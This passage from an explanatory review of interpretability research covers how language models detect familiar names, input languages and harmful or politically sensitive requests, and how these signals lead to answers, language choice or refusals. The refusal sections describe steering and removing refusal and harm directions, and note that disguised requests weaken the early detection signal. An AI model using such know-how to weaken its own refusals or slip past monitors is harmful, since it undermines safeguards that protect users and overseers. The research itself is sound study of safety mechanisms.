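The two accounts also differ on what the switch blocks. In Gemma, an unfamiliar name reduces the retrieval of facts, whereas in Claude a familiar name blocks the refusal and the sports pathway runs either way. A model could do both, which would explain the behaviour better than either mechanism alone, because reduced retrieval would explain the missing answer and the unblocked refusal would explain the apology.

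### When a familiar name misleads

A detector of familiar names can lead a model to answer even when it doesn't know the requested fact. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. The model declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous member of Lindsey's team.

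The difference seems to come from the familiarity signal. On the Karpathy question, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Strongly inhibiting these familiarity features strengthened the "can't answer" features, and the model eventually refused. On the Batson question, none of the "known answer" features were active. Activating them made the model invent an answer, and stronger activation increased the effect.

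The Karpathy case responds to the same controls as the artificial ones, which is good evidence that the circuit contributes to a real error. The name "known answer" overstates what the features detect, because they were active when the model had no correct answer. Lindsey and colleagues say that the model may only be guessing what it is likely to know from how familiar the name is.

Cheang and colleagues studied errors of this kind on a larger scale. They collected Llama 3 8B's answers to 12,293 factual prompts, and 3,506 of the answers were correct. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", because the model had relied heavily on the name. An example is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", since Obama is strongly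 associated with Chicago but was born in Honolulu.

About 16% of the errors were associated. This share rose sharply with the subject's popularity, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Among the least popular subjects, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were other errors, so about 1% of all errors were associated. Among the most popular, the figures were 14% and 34%, so about 29% of errors were associated. The exact shares depend on the cutoff, which is the average for correct answers. This is a strict cutoff because some correct answers also fall below it.

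For associated errors, the model's internal processing looked much like ordinary recall. Corrupting the name's representation changed the predictions about as much as it did for correct answers, and the representations had similar lengths. For the other errors, the representations were about 5% shorter in layers 10 to 15. Blocking attention also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers, but that similarity follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups.

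They then trained the model to refuse one kind of error while keeping its correct answers. It learned to refuse 82% of the unassociated errors but only 33% of the associated ones. One would expect this if refusal training relies on familiarity, because a missing fact about a familiar person leaves the model in nearly the same state as a fact it can recall.

A signal closer to the answer might do better. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in the chat version of Gemma 2B, a separate model with 18 layers. They left out questions the model refused, then used a sparse autoencoder at layer 13 to compare feature activations at the last token before the answer. The best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 73.2, meaning it would rank a random right answer and a random wrong answer in the correct order about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

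On web text, the feature is active where information is missing, as in a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". It therefore seems to represent the general idea that something is unknown. It also carries some information about the errors the model makes after deciding to answer. But the evidence is correlational, and 73% is far too low for a reliable test of whether a particular fact is available.

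### Other models and languages

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve chat models from four families for familiarity signals. The dataset contains 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, evenly spread over ten levels of Wikipedia readership, and 240 invented names. Brzezinka trained probes on activations at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer. In the largest model of each family, the probes separated real from invented names with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93. A classifier given only the letters in the names reached 0.79, so spelling may explain part of the probes' success.

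The signal is graded in some models and closer to a yes-or-no judgement in others. In Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with readership. In Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.11, although the probes still separated real from invented names. More exposure to a language seems to make the signal more graded. Continued training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in a model based on Mistral-NeMo and from 0.19 to 0.36 in one based on Llama 3.1.

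The signal also persists when the language of the question changes. Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and tested them on English questions about the same people and places, and vice versa. The probes kept 96% to 101% of their original AUROC. On names not in the training set, the probes for four Bielik models kept at least 98%, but those for two Gemma-4 models kept only 74% to 93%. Since the names stayed the same, the experiment tests robustness to the wording around a name more than recognition of a name in another language or script. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) reports more broadly that a linear signal for whether a question lies within the model's knowledge forms in the middle to middle-upper layers and transfers between languages.

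A model can have a known-entity detector and still not refuse. In Brzezinka's tests, the largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models each gave 1,600 answers without refusing once. Qwen3-14B answered questions about 240 real entities and was mostly right about seven of them, even though a probe could distinguish real names from invented ones. These models have a readable familiarity signal but show no sign of a gate that turns it into a refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B appears to attempt an answer by default rather than refuse.

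Gemma-4-12B does refuse to answer, but familiarity only partly explains its refusals. It declined to answer 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about real cities. Brzezinka attributes the gap to a policy of caution about biographies that acts in addition to the familiarity signal.

Steering this model gave a more balanced result than Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. Brzezinka took the average difference between activations for well-known athletes and for obscure or invented ones, and added it at layer 30 in varying amounts. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure or invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent invented biographies for them.

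The pushes were also much weaker. Brzezinka scales each one by the typical size of a single entry in the 3,840-dimensional residual stream, which makes the push towards "unfamiliar" about 39% of the stream's length and the push towards "familiar" about 13%. But the experiment added the direction at every position while the model wrote its answer, so the total disturbance was larger than at any single position. Random directions of the same length never caused a refusal. They garbled the output instead, so they are a poor test of whether other meaningful directions would have worked too.

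Gemma-4-12B also has a later signal for refusal. Among the obscure and invented athletes, familiarity in the middle layers barely predicted which questions the model would refuse (AUROC about 0.6), while activations in the late layers predicted this well (0.96 to 0.98). Steering away from a refusal direction at layer 44 cut refusals from 73% to 36%, but steering towards it had no effect for well-known athletes. This direction is nearly perpendicular to the familiarity direction (cosine −0.14). Familiarity therefore looks like a strong input to the refusal decision rather than the decision itself.

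### How the evidence does on the four tests

**The familiarity signal appears before the model retrieves an entity's attributes.** In Gemma 2 2B, the familiarity features work best around layer 9, well before heads L18H5 and L20H3 retrieve attributes. But the signal depends on an earlier step of recall, identifying the entity. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features specific to Michael Jordan activate the "known entity" features, so the model has already identified him when the familiarity signal appears. Brzezinka's probes are weaker evidence on timing because they read the end of the question, where heads may already have moved some facts.

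The known-entity feature carries little information about any particular entity, because it is active on known players, films, cities and songs alike. This evidence is indirect. A direct test would measure how well the feature's strength predicts facts such as a player's team or a song's genre among familiar names.

**Setting the signal changes behaviour both ways.** Gemma-4-12B meets this criterion most clearly. Gemma 2 2B responds strongly to "unknown" but weakly to "known", and Claude responds both ways only under strong interventions. Llama 3.1 8B fails in one direction, since the "known" feature did not reduce its refusals.

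The largest gap in the evidence is whether the effect passes through the gated computation. Ferrando and colleagues showed in separate experiments that their features change attention and that they change refusal. In the refusal test, they also steered at tokens after the name, where the features could affect the answer without changing the name's key. Brzezinka likewise notes that steering does not show that the model's natural familiarity signal feeds its refusal decision.

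Researchers could use a hold like Gao and Gao's to test this, adding the "unknown" feature at the name alone while freezing how much attention every later head pays to each token. If the refusals disappeared, the feature would be causing them mainly by reducing attention. If they remained, the heads would still be copying the "unknown" signal to the end of the prompt, where it could set off a refusal directly. The circuit in Claude makes the second result plausible, because its "can't answer" features need only a signal that the name is unfamiliar, not a failed attempt at recall.

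## Language detectors and the choice of output language

Detecting the input language and choosing the output language are separate tasks. A model that reads "What is the German word for 'bridge'?" has to recognise English and write German. Usually, though, the two languages match. French text tends to continue in French, and a question in Chinese usually gets an answer in Chinese. On such text, a signal for "the input is French" would look the same as a signal for "write French". Researchers need prompts where the two languages differ, such as translation requests, to tell the signals apart.

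### Neurons that identify a language

The first clear candidates for language detectors were single neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for them in seven open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They averaged each neuron's activation over passages from the European Parliament's proceedings and trained probes to predict the language from only one or a few neurons. One neuron fired almost only on French text, although it also fired on French names in other languages.

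Fixing one such neuron at zero raised the prediction loss on French by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons. In the largest, with about 524,000, the loss rose by only 0.2%. Other kinds of text were nearly unaffected. The larger model apparently depends much less on any single neuron, even one that detects French very well. The experiment also can't separate the two jobs, because the loss on French text would rise whether the model had stopped understanding French or had started to predict English words. (A German neuron that helps a small model complete particular word sequences comes up in the section on training.)

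Later searches found many more of these neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists several that perfectly separate Arabic prompts from prompts in other languages. They are spread through the model, and many seem to have narrower functions, such as producing one part of speech in one language. The study found no neuron that controls the output language by itself. The section on setting switches covers reports of such neurons in other models.

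### Language features in sparse autoencoders

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features instead of neurons in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used translations of the same sentences into ten languages, which holds the meaning constant, and scored every feature for every language:

score for French = (mean activation on French) − (mean activation on the other nine languages)

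For most languages, one feature scored far above the rest, but the score measures strength as well as specificity. A feature that averages 50 on French and 20 elsewhere gets the same score, 30, as one that averages 30 on French and 0 elsewhere, even though only the second is specific to French.

These features respond to context as well as to individual words. Deng and colleagues took short sentences that end in a noun and swapped the noun for its translation. After a Spanish beginning, a French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more than it did alone, and activated its own language's feature less. Both effects were larger in deeper layers and larger for French than for Korean. The test used only five sentences per language, but it suggests that the features track something like the language of the passage.

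Removing the top two features for a language from the residual stream greatly increased the loss on that language and had much less effect on other languages. In some layers, removing both French features together increased the loss on French more than the two separate removals combined, as would be expected if each feature can partly substitute for the other. In six layers, the second French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, and removing it there increased the loss on Spanish too.

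Deng and colleagues then used the features to build a gate. Adding a steering vector at every token can make a model continue French text in another language, but it also disturbs text in other languages. They added the vector only at tokens where the features for the original language were active. With this gate, steering at three layers beat ungated steering at one layer in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, and usually did less damage to other languages. Because the researchers built the gate themselves, the result shows only that the features detect language accurately enough to control a switch, and doesn't show whether the model uses them that way.

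### How Claude combines a concept with a language

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for antonyms, which are active in all three languages, together activate features for largeness. In parallel, other features track the language, for example by detecting an opening quotation mark in French text. The largeness and language features then together promote the right word. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the circuit, 20 were active on all three prompts, although only 10 appeared in all three simplified graphs.

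The researchers replaced each ingredient separately:

- **The operation.** Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. This took six times the features' natural activation, and the output changed at about four times in every language.
- **The word.** Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
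- **The language.** Replacing the language features in the first few layers changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

The third swap shows that the output follows the detected language when the prompt doesn't specify a different one. It doesn't show what happens in translation, because the expected answer to each of these prompts is in the prompt's own language.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that English is the default output, which makes this circuit another candidate for a default circuit. The shared features for largeness promote the English word more directly than the French or Chinese words, which depend more on language-specific features. The English quotation-mark features work mainly by suppressing other features that would lower the score of "large" and raise the scores of its equivalents in other languages.

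Languages share features mostly in the middle layers, while the first and last layers are more specific to each language. This sharing also seems to increase over a passage. In preliminary results, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs have more active features in common than the first sentences do.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing a language detector connected to a later output stage. The team trained small 12-layer models on five languages and traced features with the same method as Lindsey and colleagues. A few features in the last layers were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language, and these features received input from early features and from the tokens themselves. In Claude, however, the early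 features that signal the output language appeared only in particular contexts.

Replacing one language's late features with another's made words in the new language much more likely, but producing exactly the right word usually required changing more features or trying several strengths. Models trained mostly on English had fewer of these features for English than for other languages, which fits with English being a default. The shared middle layers formed even in a model trained on no English, so they don't depend on English being dominant.

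### When the input and output languages differ

Naming a language in the prompt can override the detectors. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) reports that activating a language's neurons made the model write in that language more often when the prompt left the choice open. When the prompt named the output language, the same intervention usually changed little. The paper suggests that naming a language activates its neurons, which offset the artificially activated ones. In the one exception, activating Chinese neurons led Llama 2 7B to write more Chinese when asked to translate into Japanese. Chinese and Japanese share many neurons in that model.

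Translation is a better test of how a model chooses its output language. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) used it to separate the target language from the meaning of a sentence. Each normal prompt gave five example translations and then a new sentence, with no instruction. One altered version used correct translations into a mixture of wrong languages as its examples, and another used unrelated sentences in the right language. Patching activations from normal prompts into each altered version showed which heads carry the missing information.

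Only five to ten heads, fewer than 1% of the total, stood out in each case, and they were much the same across 20 translation directions. The heads for language and the heads for meaning were mostly separate. In Gemma 3 12B, about 23% of the heads in the top 5% for language were also in the top 5% for meaning (a Jaccard index of 0.13), compared with about 5% for random groups.

Adding the average output of about 1% of the heads from each group made the model translate without examples or instructions about as well as it did with instructions. Setting the language heads' output to zero left the model unable to write in the correct language. These heads are good candidates for the part that chooses the output language, because the source sentence alone does not specify which language to write in.

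### Removing neurons and adding a direction

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) compared removing language neurons with adding a language direction. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between matched English and Chinese prompts by how strongly its output favours English over Chinese tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the 50 highest-scoring neurons were all in the last four of 36 layers. Removing them did not change the output language, and neither did removing 200.

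The researchers then took the difference between the vectors the model uses to score common Chinese and English tokens, and added this direction at the last token position while the model generated its answer. At layer 20, 99.1% of 580 English prompts got fluent, correct answers in Chinese. The effect depended heavily on the layer:

| Layers | Effect of adding the Chinese direction |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Garbled output |
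| 9–22 | Switch to Chinese, in up to 100% of 90 prompts |
| 24 and above | No switch |

Even within the middle range, adding the direction sometimes changed the content of the answer. When the researchers added it at layer 12 and asked for the capital of France, the model gave the capital of Belgium. When they added it at layer 18, the model correctly named Paris in Chinese. At the strength used in the main test, the intervention also reduced the model's preference for refusing harmful requests over complying by about half.

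Removing components and adding to their signal can give different results for several reasons, one of which is redundancy. Suppose 40 components each add 0.5 to a signal for English, and the model writes English whenever the total is above zero. Removing ten of them lowers the total from 20 to 15, so the model still writes English. Adding −30 along the same direction instead lowers the total from 20 to −10, and the model switches to another language.

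The search also looked only at MLP neurons, so it could not find language heads like those in the translation study. It favoured neurons that act directly on the token scores. These are mostly in the last layers, where even adding the direction no longer switched the language. Removing 200 neurons found this way did not switch the language either, but that is weak evidence against a compact switch in earlier layers.

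The direction worked in only three of the 19 models tested, all from the Qwen family. It failed at every layer of Gemma-3-4B and in all five Llama models, although a sentence in the paper's appendix describes Llama as steerable. Liu and colleagues propose that success requires bilingual training and a moderate ratio between the last MLP's contribution and the residual stream's. But Qwen3.5-2B meets both conditions and still produced garbled text. They also list a ratio of 0.57 for Qwen3-4B in this test, which is the same ratio they report for refusal, but they report 0.20 for language.

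A different direction worked in some of the same models. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, derived it from the activations themselves by finding the main component of variation that best separates matching sentences in two languages. The table compares the three models that appear in both studies. Its percentages are the share of Srivastav's outputs, over all layers and strengths tested, that switched language without heavy repetition.

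| Model | Token-score direction, English to Chinese | Activation direction, English to Chinese | Activation direction, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Garbled | 28.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Garbled | 6.6% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Garbled | 13.7% | 36.5% |

The low percentages include many settings that were unlikely to work, and every model switched completely in both directions at some setting. The activation direction also worked in Gemma-4-12B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Srivastav's criterion was looser, since an output could count as a success without being correct. Still, the failures in Llama probably reflect the direction and strength used more than how Llama represents language. Results like these are generally hard to predict, and *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) describes language steering with sparse autoencoders as brittle, with success varying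 between models and layers.

Srivastav also measured strength as a multiple of the natural distance between the two languages. In Qwen3.5-2B, the natural distance was enough to switch the output from Spanish to Chinese at layer 20, while switching from Chinese to English at layer 18 took twice the natural distance. At five times the natural distance, 99.4% of the characters the model wrote in response to English prompts were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same length.

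Removing this direction had little effect in the early and middle layers. At the last layer, removing it reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%, and the model mostly wrote English. Srivastav considers the direction a useful part of a broader representation that may be distributed. This fits the other evidence that many neurons and heads contribute to the language signal. A single direction can capture enough of their combined signal to change the output, although no single neuron in these experiments could.

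### A switch or an input?

The language signal does well on the first three of the four tests for a switch. It can be read in the first few layers of Claude, before the model has determined a word. It also carries little of the answer's meaning. When Srivastav steered Qwen3.5-2B towards Chinese on 200 science questions, the model reasoned in Chinese on 98% of them. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 80.5%, mostly because some answers were in an invalid format. Of the 174 valid answers, 92.5% were correct.

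Setting the signal works in both directions too. Steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in all eight comparisons with English, but neither direction was consistently easier between Chinese and Spanish.

A model could pass all three of Lindsey and colleagues' swap tests without a gate. Suppose the concept of largeness adds 5 to the scores of both "large" and its French equivalent, "grand", and a French signal adds 4 to every French word. "Grand" then scores 9, "large" scores 5, and an unrelated French word scores 4. Replacing the French signal with an English one gives "large" the highest score. The language and the concept each add a fixed amount, so neither controls the other.

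In this account, "French" is one input to the answer, like "Texas" in the question about Dallas. Researchers could test whether the language signal is instead a gate by varying the strength of the concept while holding the signal at several levels. If the concept's effect on the score of "grand" stayed the same at every level, the two effects would be additive. If it nearly disappeared without the French signal, the signal would be acting as a gate.

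There is some evidence that the direction in Qwen3-4B does more than directly raise the scores of Chinese tokens. Adding it worked at layer 20 but had no effect at layer 24 or later. A direct effect on the scores should have been about as strong from those later layers, barring cancellation by a subsequent layer, so the switch must depend on processing between layers 20 and 24. That processing could be a language-specific stage that turns a shared meaning into words. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that move activations from a shared space towards the space of one language, and those that move them furthest are the most specific to that language.

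If such a stage is the gated computation, the language signal may be a switch with one setting per language. None of these studies froze that stage while changing the early signal, so it is unknown whether the signal passes the fourth test. The signal clearly does not control the work on meaning in the middle layers, which runs whichever language the model writes in. Removing the signal for Chinese mostly leaves the model to answer the same question in English, whereas an unfamiliar name can leave it with no answer to give.

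## From detecting a sensitive request to refusing it

Chat models refuse some questions, such as those about unfamiliar names, because they lack the facts. Their developers also train them to refuse some requests they could answer, including requests for help with hurting people and, in some Chinese models, questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

A model could use a single signal both to mark a request as harmful and to produce the refusal. Alternatively, it could work in two steps, with an early part of the model detecting the harm and a later part determining the response. Only the two-step design contains a switch. Models usually refuse requests they recognise as harmful, so the two designs look alike on most prompts. Cases where detection occurs without refusal, or refusal without detection, are more useful for telling them apart.

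### From one refusal direction to several

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in many open models depends on a single direction in the residual stream, which differs between models. Adding this direction makes the model refuse. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* infers a rough sequence from this result, in which the early-middle layers compute whether the model should refuse, the middle layers write the outcome to the residual stream, and later layers turn it into a refusal.

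It was less clear what the direction represented. Researchers usually find it by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, but a chat model refuses most of the harmful ones, so the comparison mixes signals of harm with signals of an upcoming refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the directions in earlier studies may represent harm in general more than refusal.

There also seems to be more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found cones of them. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in which none has a negative weight, and every mixture in these cones affected refusal. The researchers also found several directions that work independently, meaning that changing one leaves the others unaffected. This is a stricter test than being perpendicular, because later layers can combine perpendicular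 signals.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar variety in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced its refusals of 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential. These features fell into loose groups, which suggests a mechanism more complicated than one yes-or-no classifier. So a direction that changes refusal is weak evidence for a single gate, because it may be one of several inputs to the decision.

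### Judging a request harmful without refusing it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used models' mistakes to separate detecting a harmful request from refusing it. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. At each position, they checked whether the activations for harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted were more like those for other harmful requests or those for other accepted requests.

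When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for refused harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but those for accepted harmless requests a few tokens later, at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The activations thus reflect harmfulness at the end of the instruction and whether the model will refuse at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

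Adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the allowed answers. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", whereas representing the request as more harmful would favor "Certainly".

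The refusal direction therefore seems to promote words of refusal, whatever they mean in context. When a reader pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting such words. A signal that works this way fails the fourth test for a switch, because its effect doesn't pass through a later computation. Harmfulness is a better candidate for the detector's signal.

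When further training changed whether a model refused, its harmfulness signal barely changed. The harmfulness direction varied from one type of risk to another, while the refusal direction was more consistent. This would fit a design in which several detectors feed into a shared decision about whether to refuse.

*HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are close together in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. A low cosine similarity at one layer therefore doesn't show that the two directions are separate throughout the model.

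Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a clearer separation between harm and refusal in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At layer 11 of 19, the harm direction was nearly the same in English as in five Indian languages (cosines of about 0.9). The change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer (cosine at most 0.10) and grew much larger towards the output. They measured harm on the prompt and refusal at the point where the model reaches its verdict, which may explain part of the difference from *HARC*.

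The harm direction can cause refusals even though it is perpendicular to the refusal signal. Kompella and Mahajan added it at layer 10 as the model generated each token, scaled to about 27% of the residual stream's length. The model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had answered without the addition, but only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. The effect also depended on the layer. In a separate comparison, adding the harm direction worked on 93% of requests at layer 8 but only 29% at layer 14.

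Adding the direction in a single pass made refusal words about 5.5 times as likely when read out at layer 10, but the increase had vanished by the last layer. The harm signal evidently does more than raise the scores of refusal words. Its effect builds up over many tokens, as one would expect if it passed through a larger computation. This buildup may be specific to models that reason in writing. Kompella and Mahajan's second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, doesn't reason in writing, and they checked only the late refusal-writing stage there.

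### How many kinds of harm become one "harmful request"

Recognising a harmful request can take some reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it declines to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture produces a toxic gas. Neither ingredient is a warning sign alone, so the detector here depends on the model first recalling that the mixture is toxic.

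Lindsey and colleagues found two groups of features behind such refusals. Features in the first group respond to particular dangers, such as backdoors in code, and are active mostly on the kind of text used in pretraining. They activate the second group, general "harmful request" features that respond to many kinds of harm, typically when a user asks the assistant for something inappropriate. These in turn activate features for refusal.

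The researchers also found very few refusal features when they trained their feature-finding tool only on pretraining text. They propose that the model learns about separate harms in pretraining and that fine-tuning then combines these concepts into a general "harmful request" feature. This explanation fits the connections in the finished model, but they didn't observe those connections forming.

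*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares stages of training in OLMo-3, using the intermediate versions that Ai2 publishes. The direction that separates refused from accepted requests in the finished model had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with its counterpart in the base model. Chance would rarely give more than 0.07, so the base model contains a weak precursor. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports a stronger link in two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, where the chat version's refusal direction also works in the base version. Post-training probably builds on an existing tendency to refuse, to a degree that differs between models.

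The finished OLMo-3 seems to use little of its moral knowledge when it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson copied progressively more of the model's representation of moral content between 42 pairs of matched requests. The more he copied, the more the model's moral judgements changed, but the effect on refusal levelled off after a single harm direction. That direction looks like the narrow signal a switch requires, though it can't be the whole input, because about three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representation. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, refusal depended on broader moral content.

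### The same topic, four different responses

If training connects detection to a response, different developers could connect the same signal to different responses. Frank (2026) studied this in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, using questions about topics that are politically sensitive in China, including Tiananmen Square, Tibet and Hong Kong. He calls the step between detection and response *routing*.

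The table compares how well a probe could detect political sensitivity in four models with how human raters classified the models' responses in Chinese. A response could fall into several categories.

| Model | Developer | Probe accuracy | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
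| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

High probe accuracy can be meaningless. Frank had only 48 prompts, half of them sensitive, while a typical model's activations had 4,096 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than prompts, a probe can separate almost any two groups. Tested on the prompts it had learned from, Frank's probe scored 100% on political sensitivity, but it also scored 100% on food versus technology and on randomly assigned labels.

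The accuracies in the table come from a harder test, in which the probe learned from five political topics and then classified prompts about a sixth. It could succeed only if the sensitive topics had something in common. In a similar test on unseen prompts, accuracy with random labels was about 50%, which is chance.

This control rules out a probe that has only memorised its examples, but two problems remain. First, Frank picked the best layer for each model after seeing the results. Averaged over a fixed range of middle and later layers, accuracy falls to 78.8% for GLM-4-9B and 83.3% for Phi-4-mini, so the four models look less alike. Second, the controls were about topics outside Chinese politics, so a probe that detected only whether a question was about Chinese politics would also pass the test. Any competent model needs that information to answer the question.

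The signal may carry different information in different models. When Frank removed the political direction from Qwen3-8B, 39% of its responses described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Removing a different direction garbled nearly as many responses but produced no wrong events, so general damage probably doesn't explain the errors. In this model, the direction apparently carries facts about the topic, which counts against it on the second test for a switch. In three other models, removing the political direction produced no wrong events, but it changed little else, with accurate responses rising only from 15 to 17 out of 32.

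The response can also change between versions of a model. Qwen3-8B refused four of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, while two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none and got the highest possible propaganda score from an AI judge. The judge tends to flag political slant more often than people do, but the drop in refusals didn't mean that the newer models had become more open. If a gate controls the response, it selects among several kinds of answer, including refusal.

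### A trigger head and its amplifiers

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank looked for the components that connect detection to refusal. He paired 120 sensitive prompts with matched controls. For example, "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" had a counterpart about the Berlin Wall. He let the model begin its answer to the control, and then measured how badly the model predicted that same text after each of the two prompts:

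gap = loss after the sensitive prompt − loss after the control

He then tested individual attention heads in three ways:

- *Necessity:* Run the sensitive prompt, but give the head the activations it has on the control. The score is the share of the gap that this closes.
- *Sufficiency:* Run the control, but give the head its activations from the sensitive prompt. The score is the share of the gap that this opens up.
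- *Knockout:* Set the head's output to zero, and measure how much less the later heads contribute to refusal.

A head that scores above zero on both necessity and sufficiency is a candidate trigger, which Frank calls a gate. A head with some necessity but little sufficiency is a candidate amplifier, which strengthens the signal but doesn't start it.

In Qwen3-8B, the signal for political sensitivity forms at layers 15 and 16. The best candidate for the trigger is L17H17, a layer-17 head that contributes under 1% of the direct effect on the output. It attends to the sensitive word in sensitive prompts and to punctuation in control prompts. The main amplifiers are in layers 22 and 23 and attend mostly to formatting, so they seem to pick up the existing signal rather than read the topic again. The early signal weakens when a request is disguised, so a monitor that relies on it could miss such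 requests.

Frank found the same order of events in two other models:

| Model | Trigger head | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17H17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13H7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | L13H2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The measured effect is small for a claim of "necessity". If the gap were 2 nats per token, swapping the trigger's activations in Qwen3-8B would close 0.023 of it. The effect is unlikely to be noise, since randomly reshuffling the data's signs 10,000 times never gave as strong a result. But Frank tested only ten of the model's 1,152 heads this way, so there could be a stronger trigger among the rest.

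Some of the gap must come from the change of topic rather than from refusal, because even a model with no policy on either event would be unlikely to answer a question about Tiananmen Square with text about the Berlin Wall. A head that carries information about the topic could therefore score on both tests. Qwen3-8B refused nine of the 120 sensitive prompts by an automated count, although two human raters counted 22 and 44. Most of the measurements in this model therefore concern a tendency to refuse that didn't lead to a refusal.

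The knockout results are better evidence for a sequence, because they measure contributions to refusal words directly. In a small check on 20 pairs, removing the trigger in Qwen3-8B weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for random heads at similar depths. In Phi-4-mini, however, the strongest amplifier's contribution rose when Frank removed the trigger. MLP layers also supply about 23% of the direct push towards refusal in Qwen3-8B, and nobody has worked out which of their features matter.

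Frank screened nine more models for candidate heads but did not run the knockout test on them. The best candidates had necessity scores of 1.0% to 4.7%, and many were well past the early layers. In all four pairs of smaller and larger models from the same family, the candidate was deeper in the larger model. In Qwen2.5-72B it was 99% of the way through the network, which leaves almost nothing for it to trigger.

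Changing the signal at the detection layer affects what models write. When Frank strengthened it in Qwen3-8B on the harmless control questions, the model began to refuse many of them. The strength needed depended on the topic. No strength he tried made the model refuse the controls matched to questions about Hong Kong and Falun Gong, so the signal isn't enough to cause a refusal in every context.

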